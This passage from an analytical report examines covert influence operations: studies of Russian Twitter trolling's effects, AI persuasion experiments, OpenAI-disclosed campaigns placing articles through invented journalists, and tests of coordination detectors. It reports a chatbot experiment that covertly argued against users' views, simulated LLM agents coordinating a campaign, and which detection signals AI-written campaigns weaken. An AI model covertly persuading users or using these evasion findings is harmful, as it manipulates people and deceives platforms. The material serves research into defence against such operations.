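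With only 44 people in one group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so this is weak evidence of no effect. Bail and colleagues also looked at a longer period, from 2016 to 2018, which included 213 people who had interacted. The only usable measure for that period was how liberal or conservative people called themselves. They again detected no effect, even among the 67 people with three or more interactions. By late 2017 Twitter had also suspended many of the agency's accounts, cutting the number active each day from about 300 to 100, so the main survey covers the network after it had been partly taken down.

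In both studies, the people with the most contact already had firm political views, which may be why the tweets changed their opinions so little. This also makes the results hard to interpret, because exposure was not randomly assigned. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* makes this criticism of Bail and colleagues. It also cites a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted and in their tone after the agency's bots contacted them, but that evidence is also correlational.

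### What a null average can hide

An average over 1,496 people is little evidence about the 15 with the most exposure. An operation meant to get a few people to attend a protest or harass someone could succeed without detectably changing the average.

*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) estimates how much exposure to a political position on social media raised the chance that a user later posted in favor of it. It offers some evidence that most users changed little while a small group responded strongly. The average increase was 22 percentage points for pro-European posts and 52 for pro-Russian ones. The second figure comes from only 21 exposed users, and its reported margin of error, 0.0002, is far too small for a group of that size. The study also measured what users posted rather than what they believed, and they were exposed to each other's posts,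 not necessarily to those of a covert network.

Surveys of ordinary users also miss journalists and candidates, who can pass a claim on to many more people than the network itself reaches. Bail and colleagues say they couldn't test for effects on either group.

The effect on trust in elections is another gap in this research. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, giving them a reason to doubt the election result. An early takedown doesn't necessarily prevent this harm, and an alarming announcement about a network that reached nobody could add to it.

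### Coordination in the German #nocovid debate

A network might get other people talking even if it changes nobody's mind. Sarhan and Hegelich (2025), in *There was coordinated inauthentic user behavior in the COVID-19 German X-discourse*, tested this on 102,147 tweets with the hashtag #nocovid, posted between March 2020 and January 2023. The hashtag referred to a strategy of strict measures to bring infections close to zero, and both supporters and opponents used it. They identified 4,523 users who had repeatedly acted in sync, for example by retweeting the same post within ten minutes of each other. These users included supporters, opponents and a group of marketing bots that advertised luggage.

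They then counted coordinated and other tweets in five-minute intervals and ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve the forecast of another. The number of coordinated tweets in the previous 5 to 60 minutes did not help predict the number of other tweets. The p-values were 0.59 and 0.41, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

If this is right, removing the coordinated accounts within minutes would not have reduced the number of tweets from other users. But the test covers only the following hour, so it would miss an account that gradually drew people into the debate over weeks. It also measures the number of tweets, not the opinions of those who wrote or read them. Sarhan and Hegelich acknowledge that some of the coordination may have been genuine activism.

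They think X's ranking of posts mattered more, because tweets supporting the strategy got about twice as many retweets per follower as tweets opposing it. They concede in their discussion that differences between the two audiences could also explain that gap.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

Researchers could see how AI changed a real operation by studying DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant its operators wanted. The date of the switch is clear because some articles included the model's notes on its instructions.

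Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers used the busier part as the baseline because output had fallen in the two months before the switch. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

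The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. So AI let the operators produce more than twice as many articles with no clear loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

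A 2.4-fold increase in output could shorten the time available to stop a network, because a site would publish in about 12 days what used to take it 30. Its influence would grow as fast only if its readership did too, which Wack and colleagues did not measure.

### What AI-written text can do when people read it

Experiments in which people have to read or discuss the material find much larger effects than the Twitter surveys. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed 8,221 Americans short articles from real Russian and Iranian operations, or GPT-3's versions of them. Without an article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, compared with 47.4% after reading the real propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. Many of the claims were obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, so most readers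 probably didn't already have firm opinions about them.

Newer models are persuasive on more familiar subjects too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The results imply that a 200-word AI-written message moved people's opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with an AI by about 10. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Messages with more factual claims were more persuasive, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

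In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The models' replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words at human writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An operator whose accounts write short comments therefore loses much of the models' persuasive advantage, although matching a champion debater is still a considerable ability.

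### Why a feed is different

In these experiments, everyone receives the message, most people read it, and the researchers measure opinions immediately afterwards. People scrolling through a feed, however, may skip a post, disagree with its author or see it only because they already share its view.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

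Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, these effects are about 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Part of the gap arose because 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which the policy came up. Adjusting for this doubles the covert effect to 0.068, still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

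A chatbot's operator has advantages that most covert networks lack, including users' regular attention. Fake accounts may offset some of these advantages because they can pass for fellow citizens.

The strongest evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five left-leaning video creators from August to December 2024, and paid some of them for correct answers to quizzes about the videos. The paid participants watched 11 to 15 videos per creator on average. Their policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations further left than those of people who followed non-political creators, although the non-political group had moved right.

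Creators who rarely discussed politics had about as much effect on policy views as openly political ones, even though they made far fewer political videos. Followers found the less political creators more trustworthy, and persuasion was greatest among people who felt connected to the creators. The creators were real people making their own videos, and participants had a financial reason to watch. Still, the result suggests that fake personas who spend months posting about hobbies and family life could become more persuasive as their followers come to trust them.

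| Experiment | What people received | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | One AI-written article | Agreement rose from 24.4% to 43.5% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | One AI-written message of 200 words | About 7 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | One conversation with AI | About 13 points out of 100 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive AI conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
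| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert AI persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Chmel and colleagues | Up to five months of following real creators | About 0.1 standard deviations |

### What small and fading effects mean for timing

If a single post barely changes anyone's opinion, removing it within the first hour achieves little by itself. The total exposure a takedown prevents matters more, as does who would have seen the posts. In Eady and colleagues' data, daily exposure to foreign operations, most of it Russian, rose from about 2,000 tweets early in the campaign to 10,000 at its height and 24,000 on election day. A midsummer takedown would therefore have prevented more than half of the exposure. Twitter would not have needed to find the whole network, since 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the exposures.

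The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversations in the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Suppose a network posts at a steady rate for the 180 days before an election, every view has the same effect, and 39% of that effect is left after each 30 days. The share of the effect on election day that comes from the last 30 days of posting is then

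share = (1 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39^6) = 0.61

A takedown on day 150 would prevent only a sixth of the campaign's views, but about three-fifths of its remaining effect on opinions. So a platform that finds a network late should still remove it quickly if the election is near.

This estimate relies on a single follow-up, and if part of the effect never fades, the earlier months would matter more. In the chatbot experiment, the covert effect was larger among people who had a chance to discuss the policy within a day of the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had one within a week (0.059). This also suggests fading, though the researchers chose these groups after the experiment.

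Trust in an account may build up over months. If an operator spends most of a campaign winning followers' trust and saves its political posts for the final weeks, a takedown on day 150 might still prevent most of the persuasion. But a trusted account could also persuade people with only a few posts, so a platform that waits for a large volume of political content may act too late.

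## Cases in which news outlets or officials picked up the material

An operator doesn't need followers if an editor publishes the material or a politician repeats it. OpenAI says that, of the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). This pattern may partly reflect how reach is measured, since the Breakout Scale puts any operation that reaches mainstream news in Category Four or above, however few people read the article.

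Uptake by outsiders also limits how long a platform can wait to act. When a platform removes an account, its posts normally go too, but a published article stays up until the outlet withdraws it. To prevent the article, the platform has to stop the operator before an editor accepts it, and an editor can accept it when the network is days old and has almost no followers.

### Articles from networks with tiny followings

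The operators of "Trolling Stone" registered their fake Argentine news Pages on October 14 and 15, 2025, to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* had described him unflatteringly in June. On October 26, a Russian-speaking user edited a rebuttal of the magazine's article with ChatGPT. It appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, and the operation's accounts soon linked to copies of it on several news sites. The accounts also attacked the magazine in comments on its Facebook and Instagram posts about music.

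The placed article appeared within two weeks of the first Page and one day after the edit. If OpenAI had first noticed the operation through that edit, it would have had one day to act, and a ban might not have stopped publication because the operator already had the finished article. The operation failed on social media, even though its instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. OpenAI still rated it at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had apparently published some of its articles. OpenAI couldn't establish how the operators had submitted them or why the sites accepted them. If the operators paid for placement, the articles are weaker evidence that the operation fooled any editors.

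In the "No Bell" case, a single ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote commentary on African politics. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonize Donald Trump's team. News sites in several African countries ran many of the user's pieces under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name, but no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research register or the university's library. Godsin's photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

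Meta could remove the network's Facebook Pages but not the articles. The editors controlled those and could have run the same two searches before publishing. They sometimes had other clues, such as a garbled sentence in an article on a Ghanaian site, where someone had deleted a dash from the model's text, apparently to hide that AI had written it. OpenAI also rated this operation at the low end of Category Four.

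A larger audience or more time does not guarantee that news outlets or officials will pick up a network's material. Russian operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose website dates from February 2025. Their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the "No Bell" Pages. Yet when OpenAI described the operation in August 2026, a year and a half later, it rated the impact at the low end of Category Three. A platform that ranks networks by age or follower count would have put this one ahead of the two that got into the news.

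### Seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes "Bogus Bylines," an Iranian operation that focused mainly on placing articles. The operators invented seven journalists, each supposedly from a Western country. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write the emails offering them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles.

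The earliest article OpenAI found came out in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. OpenAI announced the bans on October 8, so editors were still publishing articles by the invented journalists within about a week of the announcement, and perhaps after the bans. At a steady pace, the operators would have placed roughly 40 articles by the end of 2025. The true number was probably lower, because The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that articles became more frequent once the war between the two countries began in 2026. A ban at the end of 2025 could have prevented most of the articles, but those already published would have remained.

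One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but X's public account information showed that he connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's showed that his account there was based in Iran. Both accounts now appear to be suspended. His posts on Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, were still online when NPR published *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) on the day of the announcement. The UK-based Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, but had taken down their author pages by then.

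The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the commenting Category Two and the articles Category Four. Better AI probably does not explain the difference, since the operators used ChatGPT for both. Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who studied the Internet Research Agency, told NPR that AI made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

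It is less certain how many people read the articles. Antoniuk reported that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read the article. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. The Daily Kos posts are also weak evidence that the operators deceived an editor, because Hoskins posted in a community section that anyone can join and where staff don't review posts before publication.

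### "Dark Clark" and its front

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented persona. It was the first operation the company rated Category Five. The operators used the persona to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, describes how they hired, paid and directed researchers. The center published more than 60 articles, many containing original research by its unwitting staff. OpenAI inferred who was in charge partly from the operators' internal reports, which discussed wages, hiring and firing.

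A front organization with honest employees is harder to expose early than one that copies its articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, which anyone could discover with a search engine. The Social Research Center's articles were mostly genuine, and its staff could truthfully have said that they knew of no Russian connection.

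OpenAI usually saw evidence of each fake only after it had been made. The operators had ChatGPT produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to make campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior about work they had already done. Linvill told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. A ban prompted by the reports could stop later fakes but not the ones already described.

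| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Fact-checkers debunk a video about Ecuadorians recruited to fight for Ukraine |
| May | Bolivia's government denies a claim in a fake recording |
| May 21 | Schools in Peru receive fake instructions to honor Ukrainian figures |
| June 16 | Ecuador's education ministry denies having authorized loyalty oaths in schools |
| July 2 | A Polish outlet reports on the school event in Peru |
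| About late July | Peru's education ministry warns that the instructions were fake |
| October 8 | OpenAI announces its bans and the operation's Russian origin |

The video in the first row appeared on TikTok and claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit its citizens. The operators also spread fake recordings of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In Bolivia, they released their video during anti-government protests. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. A fake like this can cause harm within hours, as people fill containers with water or join a protest, so a denial is of little use unless it comes very quickly.

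### One email in Peru, and a reply from the European Parliament

The fake that earned the Category Five rating started with an email, purportedly from Lima's education authority, telling schools to hold a 10-to-15-minute event about Ukraine. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи в Еквадорі*, which retells other outlets' coverage of the OpenAI report, adds that the occasion was an invented national day of cultural and linguistic diversity. The event was to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist who led a drive for Ukrainian independence around the Second World War and whose movement killed Poles and Jews.

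At least one school held such an event, according to the Peruvian outlet Extra. The operators reported that some schools had sent back photographs and that the Peruvian and Polish press had then covered the story. OpenAI found matching articles. After a Polish article about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

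The Polish article appeared 42 days after the email. The Peruvian ministry issued its warning about 60 days after the email, following an official inquiry from Ukraine's embassy, so the correction came too late for the article's first readers. Even an earlier warning to Peruvian schools might never have reached Polish readers. OpenAI's announcement came 140 days after the email.

No platform could have prevented this by removing accounts, because the essential steps were an email, a school event and a newspaper article. An AI provider could have prevented it only by identifying the operators before May 21. A school principal was probably best placed to stop the fake, and could have phoned the authority to check.

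The politician's response fits Category Five, but an analyst could reasonably argue for Category Six because the schools that held events had acted on the fake, and concrete action belongs in that category even when few people are involved. For timing, the exact rating matters less than the fact that the operation reached Category Five without first building a large audience on social media.

OpenAI also warned against trusting the operators' accounts of their success. They took credit for events they hadn't caused, and according to BlackSeaNews, they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own work. They also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had previously linked that story to Politology, a Russian network descended from the Internet Research Agency's parent organization. OpenAI couldn't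 tell whether Politology ran "Dark Clark" or the operators were boasting. A press article that matches an operator's claim doesn't establish who placed the story.

### A fake that officials exposed at once

In Ecuador, the operators tried a similar tactic, and officials publicly exposed it much sooner. Fake emails told schools to have pupils swear loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American military contractor Blackwater. A video of children taking an oath spread on social media. On June 16, the education ministry denied having authorized any such oath and blamed a false email (Chanatasig Solórzano, *¿Estudiantes deben jurar lealtad a Daniel Noboa en Ecuador?*, 2026). The education minister, Gilda Alcívar, said the emails to schools in Quito and Guayaquil had tried to impersonate the ministry (El Telégrafo, *Alcívar denuncia una presunta campaña de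 manipulación política en escuelas*, 2026). By the next day, her complaint had reached the public prosecutor.

The ministry issued its denial soon after the video attracted attention, but the email may have been circulating for some time by then. The ministry had reason to hurry because the fake was conspicuous and made the government look authoritarian. The event in Peru was short, attracted less notice and mainly harmed Ukraine, which may be why no one raised the alarm until an embassy did.

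Quick denials can also get details wrong. *Ministra de Educación presenta denuncia en la Fiscalía por manipulación política* (Moreira, 2026) included a picture from the video with a caption saying that the authorities considered it false. But BlackSeaNews reports that some Ecuadorian schools did carry out the instructions. If so, the ceremony was real even though the email was fake, and a parent who had seen the ceremony might have doubted the whole denial.

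Exposing a fake doesn't necessarily reveal who made it. Ecuadorians knew in June that someone had forged the emails, but OpenAI's evidence that the forgers were Russian came 114 days later. In the meantime, people could easily have blamed the president's supporters or his opponents. The early denial limited belief in the fake instructions but may not have limited the suspicion they caused.

### The yachts that reached Congress

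Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that specializes in staged videos and fake news sites. Its best-known early success relied on DC Weekly, the website that Wack and colleagues studied. In late November 2023, a YouTube channel with almost no followers posted a video claiming that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had spent $75 million on two yachts for him. DC Weekly turned the claim into an article, and larger accounts shared it as evidence that Ukraine was stealing American aid.

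The yachts were still for sale, and the Ukrainian government denied the story. But Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the House, shared it, and J.D. Vance, then a senator, suggested that aid would help one of Zelensky's ministers buy a bigger yacht. Senator Thom Tillis, who supported the aid, complained that his colleagues had brought up the rumor. BBC News traced all of this in December 2023. The claim had gone from an unknown channel to a debate in Congress in less than a month.

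The channel had a small following, so YouTube would not have had much reason to hurry, and removing the video after DC Weekly had published would have had little effect. Once members of Congress were repeating the claim, removing DC Weekly as well would not have taken the claim out of the debate. The story probably influenced some of the arguments over aid, but it is much harder to show that it changed a vote, because many of the politicians who repeated it already opposed the spending.

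### What remains after publication

Once a news outlet or official has picked up the material, the remaining tools are corrections, withdrawals and public exposure of the operator. Each depends on someone outside the platform or AI provider. The Middle East Monitor could remove its author pages and Ecuador's minister could disown an email, but OpenAI could do neither. OpenAI says it shared information on both "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" with the relevant authorities.

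If articles lose readers as quickly as the YouTube news videos that Sargsyan and colleagues tracked, most people who will ever read an article do so within days, so corrections also have to come quickly to help them. Withdrawing a 2025 article in October 2026 would then do little for its original readers. It can still stop later writers from citing the article, and stop the operators from using an invented journalist's published work to pitch the next editor. The latter may be the larger benefit for an operation like "Bogus Bylines", where each accepted article makes the persona look more credible.

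A denial can also spread the claim it denies, which could help the operator if few people have seen the claim. CyberScoop treats fact-checks and official denials as signs that a story has reached a mainstream audience, so a denial meant to counter a story also counts as evidence of its impact. Bolivia's government had less choice about responding, because people might have acted on a warning that the water was about to stop.

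An AI provider does have one chance to act before an outlet picks up the material. The Iranian operators drafted their pitches to editors with ChatGPT, so OpenAI could in principle have seen a pitch before the outlet accepted the article, and warned the editor. But many real freelance writers also ask ChatGPT to improve an article and a cover email, so a single request of this kind isn't suspicious. A provider would probably need to connect several bylines to the same users before it could warn anyone.

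### The cases nobody found

These cases are not a representative sample of influence operations. OpenAI can find only operators who use its models, or whose accounts another company points out, as Meta did with "No Bell". If the "Dark Clark" operators had written their reports themselves, the Peruvian email and the Ecuadorian oath might still look like unrelated local hoaxes. An operation that places articles without raising suspicion leaves no public record of its success, so news outlets and officials may pick up more material, and for longer, than the known cases suggest.

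The bias could also run the other way and make press uptake look more common than it is, because operations that get articles published may be easier for investigators to find. A published article gives them a text to match against a user's prompts, a byline to search for and a date, as with Godsin's 53 articles. A persona in a private chat group leaves much less evidence.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of failed attempts. Nobody outside the operation knows how many editors turned down the seven invented journalists, how many schools deleted the email or how many videos like the one about the yachts were never picked up. Without those numbers, nobody can estimate the chance that a planted story gets picked up on a given day, which a platform or AI provider would need to calculate how much risk another week's delay adds. The known intervals, from one day for the Rolling Stone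 rebuttal to 42 days for the Polish article, show only that planted material can be picked up well before an investigation is likely to finish.

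## Tests of how much activity a detector needs

Software that searches for coordination analyzes a record of what accounts have done. Researchers have often measured its accuracy, but few have measured how that accuracy changes as the record grows.

### How software finds coordinated accounts

Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 125 papers on coordinated behavior and found that network-based methods share four steps. Researchers first choose the accounts to study, often the most active ones, because these produce most of the posts. They then link any two accounts that have done the same thing, such as resharing the same post or using the same hashtag. They weight each link, usually by the number of actions the accounts share or by a measure that counts rare items more than popular ones. Two accounts that both share forty articles from an obscure site are more likely to be working together than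 two that both share a newspaper's front-page story. Next, the researchers delete the weak links, which could easily arise by chance, and finally look for dense clusters among the rest.

This method can link accounts that have never followed or replied to each other. But genuine supporters of a cause also form dense clusters, so researchers need further evidence, such as signs of automation, to decide whether the accounts in a cluster are fake.

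New networks are hard to find by looking for shared activity because they have done so little. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) looked for accounts that promoted the same links on X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024. They left out any account that had shared fewer than ten different links, and set strict thresholds for the rest to avoid accusing genuine users. An account that shared one new link a day would not have entered the analysis until its tenth day.

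### How the time window changes the result

Many methods count two actions as coordinated only if they happen within a set time window of each other. Weber and Neumann (2020), in *Who's in the Gang?*, tested four window lengths on 115,913 tweets about a regional election in Australia, collected over 18 days. They looked for groups of accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same tweets.

| Window | Accounts in coordinated groups | Of these, also found with the 15-minute window |
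|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 633 | 633 |
| 1 hour | 619 | 218 |
| 6 hours | 503 | 93 |
| 1 day | 815 | 100 |

Each window produced a similar number of groups but largely different accounts. Only 100 of the 633 accounts found with the shortest window were also found with the longest. Weber and Neumann expected short windows to catch deliberate boosting and long ones to pick up many coincidences. They had no complete list of which accounts were really working together, so the test can't show which window was right.

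They also searched the 2016 tweets of 1,381 accounts that Twitter had tied to the Internet Research Agency. The 15-minute window placed only 113 of them, about 8%, in coordinated groups. A platform that relied on this signal alone would have missed most of the network.

Channels that follow the same news can easily look synchronized by coincidence, even when a detector uses a short time window. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Half of all forwards came within about two hours of the original message, and one in ten within about two minutes.

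Some networks also act too slowly to be detected with a short time window. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses no fixed window. The model uses only account names and posting times to estimate how strongly one account's activity is followed by another's, and picks out groups with unusually strong connections. In tweets about COVID-19, it identified accounts that Twitter had suspended for coordination. Their matching actions were less than six hours apart in one case and more than half a week apart in another. No method could have linked the slower accounts in under half a week, and a single match that far apart would have been weak evidence of coordination.

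### Before and after a hashtag trends

*Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) is one of the few studies to have tested the same detector at several points in time. Twitter's list of trending topics included hashtags that had become popular on their own and hashtags that a sponsor had paid to promote. Twitter labeled the paid ones, so the researchers knew which were which. They collected 75 promoted hashtags from the first four months of 2013 and 852 ordinary ones from two weeks in March.

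The detector used 487 measurements, covering who posted, when, what words they used, how emotional the tweets were and how the accounts were connected. It followed these over roughly 17 hours up to a chosen moment and compared each hashtag with the most similar labeled ones. AUC, the ranking measure that Savatteri and colleagues used, was about 75% when a hashtag began to trend and rose to about 95% afterward. Overall accuracy was best nearly seven hours after trending began (20 steps of 20 minutes each).

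On average, 13% of an ordinary hashtag's tweets and 15% of a promoted one's came before it trended. A platform that acted when a promoted hashtag trended could still have affected about 85% of its tweets, but would have had to rely on the weaker detector. Tweets came fastest around the time of trending, so many of them had already been posted by the time the detector performed best.

Before a topic trended, the detector relied most on who was posting, as Dogan and colleagues' meme predictor did in its first half hour. The timing of tweets and the connections between accounts became more useful after more people had joined in, while the wording was about equally useful throughout.

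Some of the detector's mistakes were understandable. It missed several promoted hashtags that may have been genuine conversations before anyone paid to promote them. It also flagged #madmen, which counted as an error because nobody had paid Twitter to promote it, although advertisers had promoted it on television and radio.

These results are only a rough guide to covert networks. The promoted hashtags were open advertising, which the researchers used because reliable examples of hidden campaigns were scarce. The detector also needed a trending hashtag to examine, and most networks never make anything trend.

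### Finding a few accounts among hundreds of thousands

Many published tests make detection look easier than it is because they contain too high a share of fake accounts. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, cite one study with 2 to 25 genuine accounts for each fake one, and another in which fake groups sometimes outnumbered genuine ones by four to one. By contrast, Twitter estimated that the Internet Research Agency produced about 0.74% of tweets related to the 2016 election.

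Smith and colleagues tested their own method on four topics in which coordinated accounts made up between 0.05% and 0.3% of all accounts. The method combines two kinds of weak evidence, the hashtags that accounts use and warning signs such as an empty profile or extremely frequent posting. It first picks out hashtags that are unusually common among accounts with warning signs. It then sorts all the accounts into one large ordinary group and a few small suspicious ones, without using examples of known fake accounts.

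The researchers scored the method by PR AUC, the measure Dogan and colleagues used for memes. Guessing would get a score equal to the share of coordinated accounts, which was at most 0.003. The researchers also trained a version on the correct answers to see how well the method could do at best.

| Topic and operator | Period | Accounts | Share coordinated | Score | Score when trained on the answers |
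|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang (China) | January 1 to April 9, 2021 | 450,000 | 0.30% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong (China) | March 14 to April 15, 2020 | 970,000 | 0.21% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US presidential debates (Iran) | October 1 to 21, 2020 | 110,000 | 0.05% | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Black Lives Matter (Russia) | June 2016 | 69,800 | 0.17% | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Even the lowest score is 76 times better than guessing, but most of the accounts flagged on that topic would belong to genuine people. The method did best on the two topics with the most tweets, which each had over a thousand coordinated accounts. The other two had 59 and 121. Smith and colleagues suggest that the smaller datasets may explain the lower scores, although the warning signs also fit those two operations poorly.

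This is weak evidence that more activity makes detection easier, because the researchers compared different networks instead of testing one network at successive dates. The periods ranged from three weeks to over three months, far longer than the life of most posts. However, strong clues can make up for limited data. A simplified version of the method still worked with about 500 accounts when both the warning sign and the hashtag were much more common among the operators than among other users.

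This study, like most tests of this kind, used networks that a platform had already caught as its correct answers. The scores therefore measure how well software can rediscover those networks, and they may overstate how well it would find networks that Twitter never noticed. The scores could also be too low, because if the software found a network that Twitter had missed, it would count as a false alarm.

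The way the researchers collected ordinary tweets may also have helped the detector. They gathered the ones about Black Lives Matter in July 2023, seven years after people posted them. By then, Twitter had probably suspended many spammers and other suspicious-looking accounts that the detector might otherwise have confused with the Russian ones.

### What changes when AI writes the posts

Many detection methods date from a time when operators mostly copied and pasted. To test them against AI-written posts, Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted artificial campaigns in their real Telegram data. Each campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels, which posted mainly ordinary commentary and sometimes promoted a fictional story. The researchers then ran five detectors on the fake and real channels together.

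Surface signals, such as identical text, shared links and close timing, weakened most. Detectors that looked for one of them found the campaigns that had left that trace, but did little better than chance on the others. Similarity of meaning was much more durable. To measure it, software converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. This method separated the fake channels from the real ones almost perfectly in every campaign that promoted its story often, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

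Low-volume campaigns were much harder to find. Among the ten channels that meaning-based detection ranked as most suspicious, on average no more than one was fake, even though the method had an AUC of 0.94 for one campaign and 0.87 for another. Some genuine channels resembled each other more closely than the fake ones did, usually because they relayed the same sources, so they ranked highest. All the campaigns ran for two weeks, so the study can't show whether watching for longer would have helped.

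The detector had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels to catch 80% of the fake ones in the harder of these two campaigns. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and about 30% of those offering alternative views on geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, had nearly the opposite bias during the war between Iran and Israel, when it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but a platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet networks could end up penalizing one political side.

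Simulations show which signals might appear if AI agents ran a campaign without human direction. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) used 10 AI agents as operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 that behaved like ordinary users. The operators' posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91 (1 means identical), compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users. Operators also reshared many of the same posts, with an overlap of 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.11 for ordinary users. Between 82% and 96% of the operators' reshares were of one another's posts.

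The operators coordinated in this way even when they didn't know which accounts were their teammates. When they were told, they coordinated nearly as closely as when they held regular votes on strategy. But the researchers didn't ask the operators to hide and gave all ten the same goal, so the gap between operators and ordinary users is probably wider than it would be on a real platform.

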